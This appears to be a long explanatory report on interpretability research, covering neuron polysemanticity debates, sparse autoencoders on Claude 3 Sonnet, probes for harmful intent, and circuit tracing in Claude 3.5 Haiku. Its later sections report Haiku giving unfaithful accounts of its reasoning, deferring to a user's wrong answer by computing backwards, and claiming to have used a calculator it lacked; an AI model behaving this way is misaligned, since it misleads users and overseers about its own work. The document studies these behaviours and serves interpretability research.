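$$\text{lift} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[s(p_e(z), y(z))\right] - \mathbb{E}_z\left[s(p_0(z), y(z))\right].$$

Here $y(z)$ is the neuron's response to a new text $z$, $p_e(z)$ is the prediction made with the label $e$, and $p_0(z)$ is an uninformed guess. The function $s$ scores how close a prediction came, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is an average over many texts. A high lift means that the label helps predict the neuron's response, but does not prove that the neuron has a single meaning.

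The OpenAI group reported that only 5,203 of the labels for GPT-2 XL, or 1.7%, explained more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and real values. A label can score badly because the neuron has mixed meanings, but also because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern, or found it but could not make good predictions from a short description. The low scores therefore don't confirm that most neurons have mixed meanings, although many people thought they did.

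### The V shape

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the internals of AI models. On 15 October 2026, Goodfire published his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata describes opening the familiar grid of cat and car images and asking, for the first time, what single thing they might show. His answer was a V shape, since a cat's face narrows to a point and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

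The idea also fits images that nobody had associated with cats or cars. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, in Head Topics, reports that the neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. He found the pattern in about five seconds after missing it during thousands of hours with the network.

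He thinks this mistake was common. He argues that when researchers call a neuron polysemantic, they are often only saying that they have no good explanation for it yet. The cause may be poor tools, a poor explanation, a network that learned badly, or true superposition, which he considers rare. He thinks the most common cause is what he calls recursive generalisation.

In recursive generalisation, a neuron starts with one pattern and adds others during training, each building on an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think that the neuron mixed unrelated things. In another model, a neuron fired on "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both.

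Under superposition, unrelated meanings can share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalisation each new meaning resembles an earlier one. Researchers could in principle test this difference by saving copies of a network throughout training and checking whether the meanings branched off one another in order. *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (Exame, 2026) reports that Cammarata proposes to study how neurons develop during training.

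Cammarata also makes a claim about large language models in general. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two ends of this range, called poles, can respond to different things. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

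If he is right, interpreting a model would take much less work, because researchers could study its neurons directly without first training a second network to separate their meanings.

### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

News reports set the 2023 figure beside the new ones, which makes it look as though researchers went from understanding almost no neurons to understanding nearly all of them. Mowshowitz, who admires the work, objects that this comparison is not like for like. Even for GPT-2 XL, where the model is the same, the two studies measured different things:

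| | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | 500 neurons chosen at random | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits |
| Who explained them | GPT-4 | Cammarata with current AI tools | Cammarata with current AI tools |
| Criterion | Label explains over half the variation | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

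Sampling error explains little of the gap between the first two columns, because a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Better tools probably explain some of it, since GPT-4 had only a few excerpts to work from and could not go back and check its guesses.

The change of criterion could matter even more. A neuron might activate strongly only on "pr" and faintly on many kinds of ordinary text. If the strong activations account for 40% of the variation, a perfect description of the neuron's one main function would still have failed the 2023 test. Measuring how much each change contributed would require applying one criterion to both sets of explanations.

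Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure for Qwen3-32B. A neuron with one pole for legal terms and the other for food would count as two clean poles, though most people would say it has two meanings. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons are clean at both poles.

### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and led the work on modular addition, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that he thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, seems to have had a similar reaction. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who counted Gao among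 the specialists who found the essay merely fine, while non-specialists were celebrating it.

Nanda's complaint about definitions is hard to dismiss. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five things researchers may mean when they say a unit has one meaning. It may fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a particular concept, have a short description, play a single causal role, or resist being split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The history of the "diy" neuron explains its meanings, but "iy" and "do it yourself" are hardly a coherent set of inputs. Cammarata accepts that some neurons mean two or three things, but he would still count each as a single neuron with grouped meanings, because the network probably treats the meanings as similar. The grouping doesn't help much in working out which meaning is active in a particular case.

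A numerical definition has the same problem. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all features, so a neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1. Suppose 4e:55 responds with 1 to cat faces and 0.8 to car fronts. It scores 1/1.8 = 0.56 if cats and cars are separate features, and 1 if the only feature is "V shape". The measure works in a toy model because the experimenter supplies the list of features, but for InceptionV1 people disagree about what belongs on the list.

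Almost any two objects share some property, so someone looking for a common thread will probably find one, even if the neuron doesn't respond to it. This is less of a concern for the V shape, because it also fits the pool table and the bullet train and implies that round things will not activate the neuron. A stronger test would vary shape and object separately. "V shape" is a good description if equally pointed objects of every kind activate the neuron equally, but it leaves something out if cats and cars still activate it more than other pointed things do.

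Cammarata has moved some way towards that second possibility. He first wrote that 4e:55 was a V-shape neuron, not a cat and car neuron. According to Head Topics, he clarified in a revision on 30 October that it still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. This answers the charge that the meanings are arbitrary, but it also means that a one-word label is incomplete.

A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the point in his favour that a neuron may track a single concept that people do not know or recognise. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see only a random mixture of examples in a neuron that tracks the entropy of a physical system. This is plausible, but it makes the general claim harder to refute, because any neuron that still looks mixed might have an undiscovered meaning.

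Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. When IBTimes UK wrote about the dispute, the technical companion paper on the language model experiments had not appeared, and the work had not been peer reviewed. Dean Ball of OpenAI greeted the essay enthusiastically, but he acknowledges in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons and wrong about what follows from that.

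### From a neuron to a decision

Suppose that Cammarata is right about 4e:55, and that it is active while InceptionV1 classifies a photograph as "sports car". The neuron's label, "V shape", then shows that the network detected a pointed outline, but not how much the outline contributed to the answer or why it did not lead to the answer "Siamese cat" instead. Explaining that requires knowing which other neurons were active and how later layers combined them.

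Nanda applies this point to safety. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone who knew both labels would see nothing alarming. There are also far more combinations than neurons. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. As in a crossword, each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can mean, so a whole network may be easier to explain than a small part of it. He also expects larger models to be easier to read, because their neurons are more specialised. He would study deception the same way, by first mapping the network and then seeing which smaller mechanisms contribute to deceptive behaviour, rather than searching for a single "deception" neuron. This might be most of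 what interpretability needs, though he calls that idea highly speculative.

Some independent work supports using neurons as a starting point. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. They also built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. This does not replicate Cammarata's audit, because a circuit can involve few neurons without each neuron having one meaning.

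*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together, without deciding in advance which behaviours to look for. It found thousands, including groups for grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed the paper's tests of necessity and sufficiency in at least one layer. The model has 32 layers, so even on those prompts, a group that passes in one layer may explain only one step in how the model produces the next word.

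## Sparse autoencoders: concepts extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet and the tests that followed

If a model's neurons have mixed meanings, researchers can look for better units among the directions in its activation space. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions automatically. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, called a dictionary. The method relies on superposition and on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction and its strength as a distance along that direction.

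In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried this on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and they argue that the typical feature has a recognisable meaning.

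### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation $h$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

The autoencoder learns the weights $e_i$ and the constant $b_i$. Because of the ReLU, a feature can be completely off. The decoder then gives each feature a direction $d_i$ and adds up the active ones, plus a constant $c$, to rebuild the activation:

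$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large sample of activations:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. The penalty includes the length of each direction, $\lVert d_i \rVert$, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

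Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder use the same three directions as its weights, and let all the constants be zero. For the activation (2, 0.3), the encoder computes 2 for A, −0.74 for B and −1.26 for C, and the ReLU leaves only A active. The decoder returns (2, 0), which loses the 0.3, so the reconstruction error is 0.3² = 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 and the loss is 0.29.

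Reducing A's strength to 1.95 raises the reconstruction error slightly, to 0.0925, but lowers the penalty to 0.195, so the loss falls to 0.2875. Training therefore favours strengths that are a little too low, a bias known as shrinkage.

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so the features come out numbered, and someone has to work out what each one stands for. Usually a language model labels them, as GPT-4 did for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. These labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

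### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The method had worked on a one-layer model, but it was unclear whether it would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. Many features in the larger ones were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

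| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

Some features responded to a concept in very different forms. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Another feature responded to mistakes in code. It fired when a variable named "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling appeared in directions written in English. It also fired on division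 by zero.

Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the features influence what the model writes. In feature steering, researchers fix a feature's strength at a value $s$ of their choice while the model runs, which changes the activation to

$$h' = h + (s - f_i)\, d_i.$$

When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Setting the code error feature to three times its normal maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. When they set that feature to a strongly negative value, the model ignored a real error and predicted the output the code would have produced without the error.

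These experiments show that the directions can control the output, but they are weaker evidence of what the features do in ordinary use, because the settings are far outside the normal range. A second kind of experiment is more informative about ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and switched off the active features one at a time. The two that contributed most to the answer "sad" rather than "happy" were a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness.

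"Scaling Monosemanticity" also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to label each one and predict its activations from the label. The features scored much higher. As with GPT-2 XL, some neurons may have scored badly because the labelling model missed a pattern. Still, for 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so the dictionary was not merely a list of the model's neurons.

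The dictionaries were far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how common it was. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest had about 12 million. The model might still represent a rare concept by combining common ones. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. The researchers also thought that extracting every feature from every layer would take more computation than training Sonnet did.

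The researchers also had no principled way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They used Claude 3 Opus to confirm that strong activations of selected features matched their labels, but it is harder to check that a feature fires every time its concept is present. They also found features for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, but warned against reading much into their existence, since a model needs to represent lying to process a novel about a liar.

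### Comparisons with simpler methods

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so later researchers asked whether dictionaries help with tasks that have a right answer, and whether they do better than methods that take less compute.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to recognise requests with harmful intent, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, which included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected dictionary features to have an advantage here, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features has fewer opportunities to learn accidental patterns.

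The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a harmful example higher than a harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 features could, and it also did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between the two probes.

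The reason is unclear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model represents, or the dictionary may lack some of those concepts. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their original argument, because a dictionary may be as likely to contain features for accidental patterns as for relevant ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues obtained a similar result on 113 classification tasks, which makes it less likely that the first result came from a task that suited the method badly. They tested whether a researcher who chooses among five standard kinds of probe by their validation scores would benefit from adding a dictionary probe to the options. On Gemma-2-9B, the dictionary probe did best in validation on 14 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average score on the test data.

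They then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour meaningful features. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabelled up to half the training examples. The dictionaries did not improve results on average under any of these conditions. On eight tasks whose test data differed systematically from the training data, the dictionaries often did worse than a standard probe.

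One of these failures occurred because a feature for "living room" did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Sonnet worked across languages, but evidently not every feature with a simple label does.

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into why researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a small advantage for dictionaries. The Anthropic probe used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while most probes use only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used Anthropic's approach on 60 tasks, the dictionary beat the competing methods 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a competing probe that could also draw on the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing the dictionary with methods that could not.

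For steering, the most direct comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models and asked each method to make the model work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

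$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \frac{1}{s_3}}.$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that responds to every question by talking fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge instead of answering it would therefore score 0 overall.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering the model, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. Dictionary features did worse than a simple method that averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the difference to the model's activations. This method was also better than the features at detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of the dictionaries' own features, so the features' worse results cannot be due to concepts missing from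 the dictionaries, though they could be due to wrong labels.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) pursue that possibility by using labelled examples to choose and name the features. Their results came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. Some of the poor performance was therefore due to how researchers selected and labelled features, not to the dictionary. But this improvement depends on labelled examples, and a dictionary is attractive partly because it can be trained without them.

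### Whether the dictionary is the network's own

In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automatic scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, and the usual measures of dictionary quality were similar too. High average interpretability scores therefore don't show that a dictionary has found what the network learned. Much of the structure may come from the language itself. Even a random network produces similar activations each time it processes the word "bridge", and an autoencoder can assign them a feature. This explanation fits the bridge feature in Sonnet less well, because random weights would not produce similar activations for the Korean and Greek descriptions of a bridge.

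Artificial data allow a stricter check because the experimenter knows the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The autoencoders for Sonnet captured at least 65% of the variation in its activations, so they could also have missed most of the features, although real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial ones.

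The size of a dictionary also affects which concepts it contains. The smallest dictionary for Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven narrower ones, a pattern called feature splitting. This is useful for someone who wants more detail, but it makes it hard to claim that any one dictionary lists the model's own concepts.

The sparsity penalty can also distort features through an effect that Chanin and colleagues named absorption in 2024. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and the word "short" as directions at right angles, and both are present with strength 1 when it reads "short". Two accurate features would have a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the directions rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty and training favours it. The "begins with S" feature then stays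 off for "short" but still fires for most other words that begin with S, and someone who inspected only its strongest activations would not notice the gap.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random numbers its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only these starting values. They reported in 2025 that about 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe something real, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses that unit in its computation. Barez and colleagues count this instability among the method's known failures, along with splitting, absorption and duplicated features.

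Finally, every dictionary leaves out part of the activation. To test whether the missing part was only noise, Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe for harmful intent on the original activations and another on the dictionary's reconstructions. The second probe scored 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The dictionary had discarded information that mattered mainly in new situations, the ones a safety monitor most needs to handle.

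### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

Most of these comparisons test how well a method detects or steers a concept chosen in advance. Defenders of dictionaries reply that their real advantage is finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues make this argument in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs examples of a named property, whereas a researcher with a trained dictionary can run a single prompt and see which of its millions of features are active. The dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, but this only has to be done once.

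While studying deception in Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for inner conflict was relevant, and they say they would not have thought to build a probe for it. They also built probes from the same few examples they had used to find certain features. They could not interpret any of these probes, and most failed to steer the model even where the feature worked. They compared only a few cases with very little data, and they acknowledge that features may not have an important advantage over probes in practice.

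Sparse autoencoders have also helped researchers check their data. When Smith and colleagues inspected their best-performing features, one seemed to respond to question marks. They found that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could score well without detecting harm. They removed this difference before the final comparison, so the ordinary probe also benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed.

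Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known collection of sentences that people had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One dictionary feature repeatedly failed to match the marks, often because the marks were wrong. When the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from the original marks on 25%. They later found the same errors with an ordinary probe, however, so the dictionary was helpful but not necessary.

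Discovery is harder to test fairly than classification, because researchers cannot say in advance what should count as a success. Smith and colleagues still expect dictionaries to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour in models. Their results favour the linear probe for recognising a known danger, and it also takes much less compute.

### Concepts that are curves

A dictionary of single directions can also mislead if the linear representation hypothesis is wrong about some concepts. A network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello seemed to be an early exception to the hypothesis, because researchers could not find simple directions for "black piece here" and "white piece here". Nanda then found that the network did use directions, but for "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece". The hypothesis held in this case, and researchers had been looking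 for the wrong concepts. Templeton and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer dictionaries, which don't require researchers to choose the concepts in advance.

Other exceptions have held up better. In 2024 Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary features with similar directions and found that several language models represent the days of the week as points on one circle and the months as points on another. When the models worked out which day comes two days after Monday, changing the position on the circle changed the answer. The helices that GPT-J uses for addition are similar curves.

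A dictionary can describe such a circle by giving each day its own feature. Every label would be correct, but the list would omit the relations between days, which the model uses in its computation. For example, it would not show that Sunday is next to Monday, or that moving forward two days means turning about 103°.

In October 2025, Anthropic researchers described a more elaborate case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters a line of fixed-width text already contains to determine where to break it. The model represents this number as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Attention heads rotate the curve to compare the line's current length with its maximum length. Each dictionary feature covers one stretch of the curve, so the features give a usable but fragmented description.

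These results require only a modest change to the hypothesis, because a circle lies in a plane and two directions define a plane. The natural unit is sometimes a group of directions together with the shape that activations form along them. Templeton and colleagues already considered this plausible in 2024. It is still unclear how many of a language model's concepts take this form.

### Models trained to be readable

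Researchers can try to train a model that is easier to interpret, instead of taking apart a finished one. Bricken and colleagues first tried this by letting only a few neurons, or in the extreme case one, be active at once. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still had several meanings.

A small example shows why. Suppose a text is in one of four equally likely situations, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next word. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict the next word exactly in A but must guess among three words in the other situations. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model predicts text better with the mixed neuron, so training produces it.

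In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They restricted the model's connections rather than its activations by forcing almost all of the weights to be zero during training, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. For a set of simple tasks, mostly in Python code, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

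One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark. Gao and colleagues could trace every step through specific parts of the model, and these parts alone were enough to do the task.

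Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, a model with fewer nonzero weights is easier to read but predicts text less well. Making the model bigger improves both readability and prediction, but they could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion weights.

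## How Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer and how it says it did

Gao and colleagues could trace whole circuits because they had trained their models to have few connections. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace part of the computation in an ordinary commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to arithmetic, poetry and other tasks. Haiku can be asked how it reached an answer, so the researchers could also compare its explanation with the computation they had traced.

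### A readable substitute for the model

A sparse autoencoder identifies the features in an activation but does not show how they arose or what they lead to. Circuit tracing uses a related tool called a transcoder, which takes the same input from the residual stream as a layer's neurons and learns to predict what those neurons will add to the stream, using only a few active features at a time. These features can then replace the neurons.

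In the version for Haiku, each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If $a^k$ lists the strengths of the features in layer $k$, the transcoder's prediction of what the neurons in layer $\ell$ will add is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^k,$$

where the transcoder learns the weights $W^{k \to \ell}$. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

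Letting features write to many layers shortens the chains researchers have to follow. On one prompt, a transcoder limited to single layers represented Copenhagen with a chain of seven features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version used only features in the first layer. But if the original model passes the concept from layer to layer, the shorter account misdescribes how the model works.

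A model that uses these features instead of its neurons is called a replacement model, and it is only a rough copy. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which left out the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the features missed and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The input to any feature $t$ also becomes a simple sum,

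$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths from $s$ to $t$. The sum also includes terms for the words of the prompt and for the corrections.

An attribution graph shows each term as an arrow, and can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. The researchers prune it by removing nodes that have little influence on the answer, either directly or through other nodes. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

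The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Researchers test it by changing features in Haiku itself. In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to combine a two-step inference with a memorised association.

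### Adding 36 and 59

In the graph for 36 + 59, some features respond to the rough size of the two numbers and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Others respond to the last digits and lead to a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which leads to features for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give the highest score to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A third path estimates the sum with medium precision.

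Features for particular pairs of digits amount to a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs one. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature detected a sum of 5 by becoming active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Swapping the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The inputs from these two sums have the same combined total as before, so at least one of the sums must also activate the feature, although neither equals 5. The network avoids this error by first recognising specific pairs and then combining the pairs that have the same result.

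When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiment supports the separation into paths, but the graph doesn't predict every effect of changing those paths.

The last-digit feature is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

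Ameisen and colleagues regard the paths as coarse and fine versions of the trigonometric method that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models. However, some features, such as those for sums starting with 9, do not fit this method.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. Haiku's account is correct that the 6 and the 9 determine the last digit, but it describes carrying a 1, while the graph shows an estimate of the sum instead. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers more accurate.

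In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the schoolbook account is behaviourally faithful, because it gives the right sum, but not explanatorily faithful. It would mislead someone who used it to predict Haiku's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 answers 85, but Haiku answered 98 when the researchers disturbed its last-digit path.

### A rhyme chosen in advance and a value worked out backwards

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also raised the score of the word "like", which prepared the comparison with a rabbit. The researchers had expected Haiku to write poetry without planning and to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

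Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made Haiku end the line with "habit", and adding a feature for "green" made it end with "green". In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues added one of two planned words, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. Where they also tried other positions, the change worked only at the line break, which suggests that the later words depend on information stored there. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

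A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, points out that the ability to choose a rhyme and then write a line that leads to it can also produce misleading reasoning. A model can choose a number in the same way and then write a calculation that leads to it.

In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user wrote that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly. It wrote down 0.8, the value that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4/5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8.

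When the problem contained the square root of 0.64, which is also 0.8, the graph included the square root of 64. Haiku then reached the right answer regardless of what the user suggested, whereas with the cosine it consistently reached the suggested answer. Anyone can run this comparison without access to internals, and it is enough to show that the written steps depended on the suggestion, while the graph also shows that the mechanism was division.

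When given no suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have missed one. They compare the behaviour to bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means giving an answer without regard for whether it is true. The evidence doesn't show that Haiku was lying, although Ameisen said in an O'Reilly podcast that a model in such cases "could be lying to you".

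### What the graphs leave out

These examples come from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they describe only a small part of the computation. Someone with practice can usually get an overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, but follow-up experiments can take longer. Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning, but according to Anthropic, understanding a circuit takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words.

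The corrections that make the replacement model match the original appear in the graph as error nodes. These nodes affect later features, but they have no interpretation and no incoming connections. When a user scrambled the letters in a request for malicious software, Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

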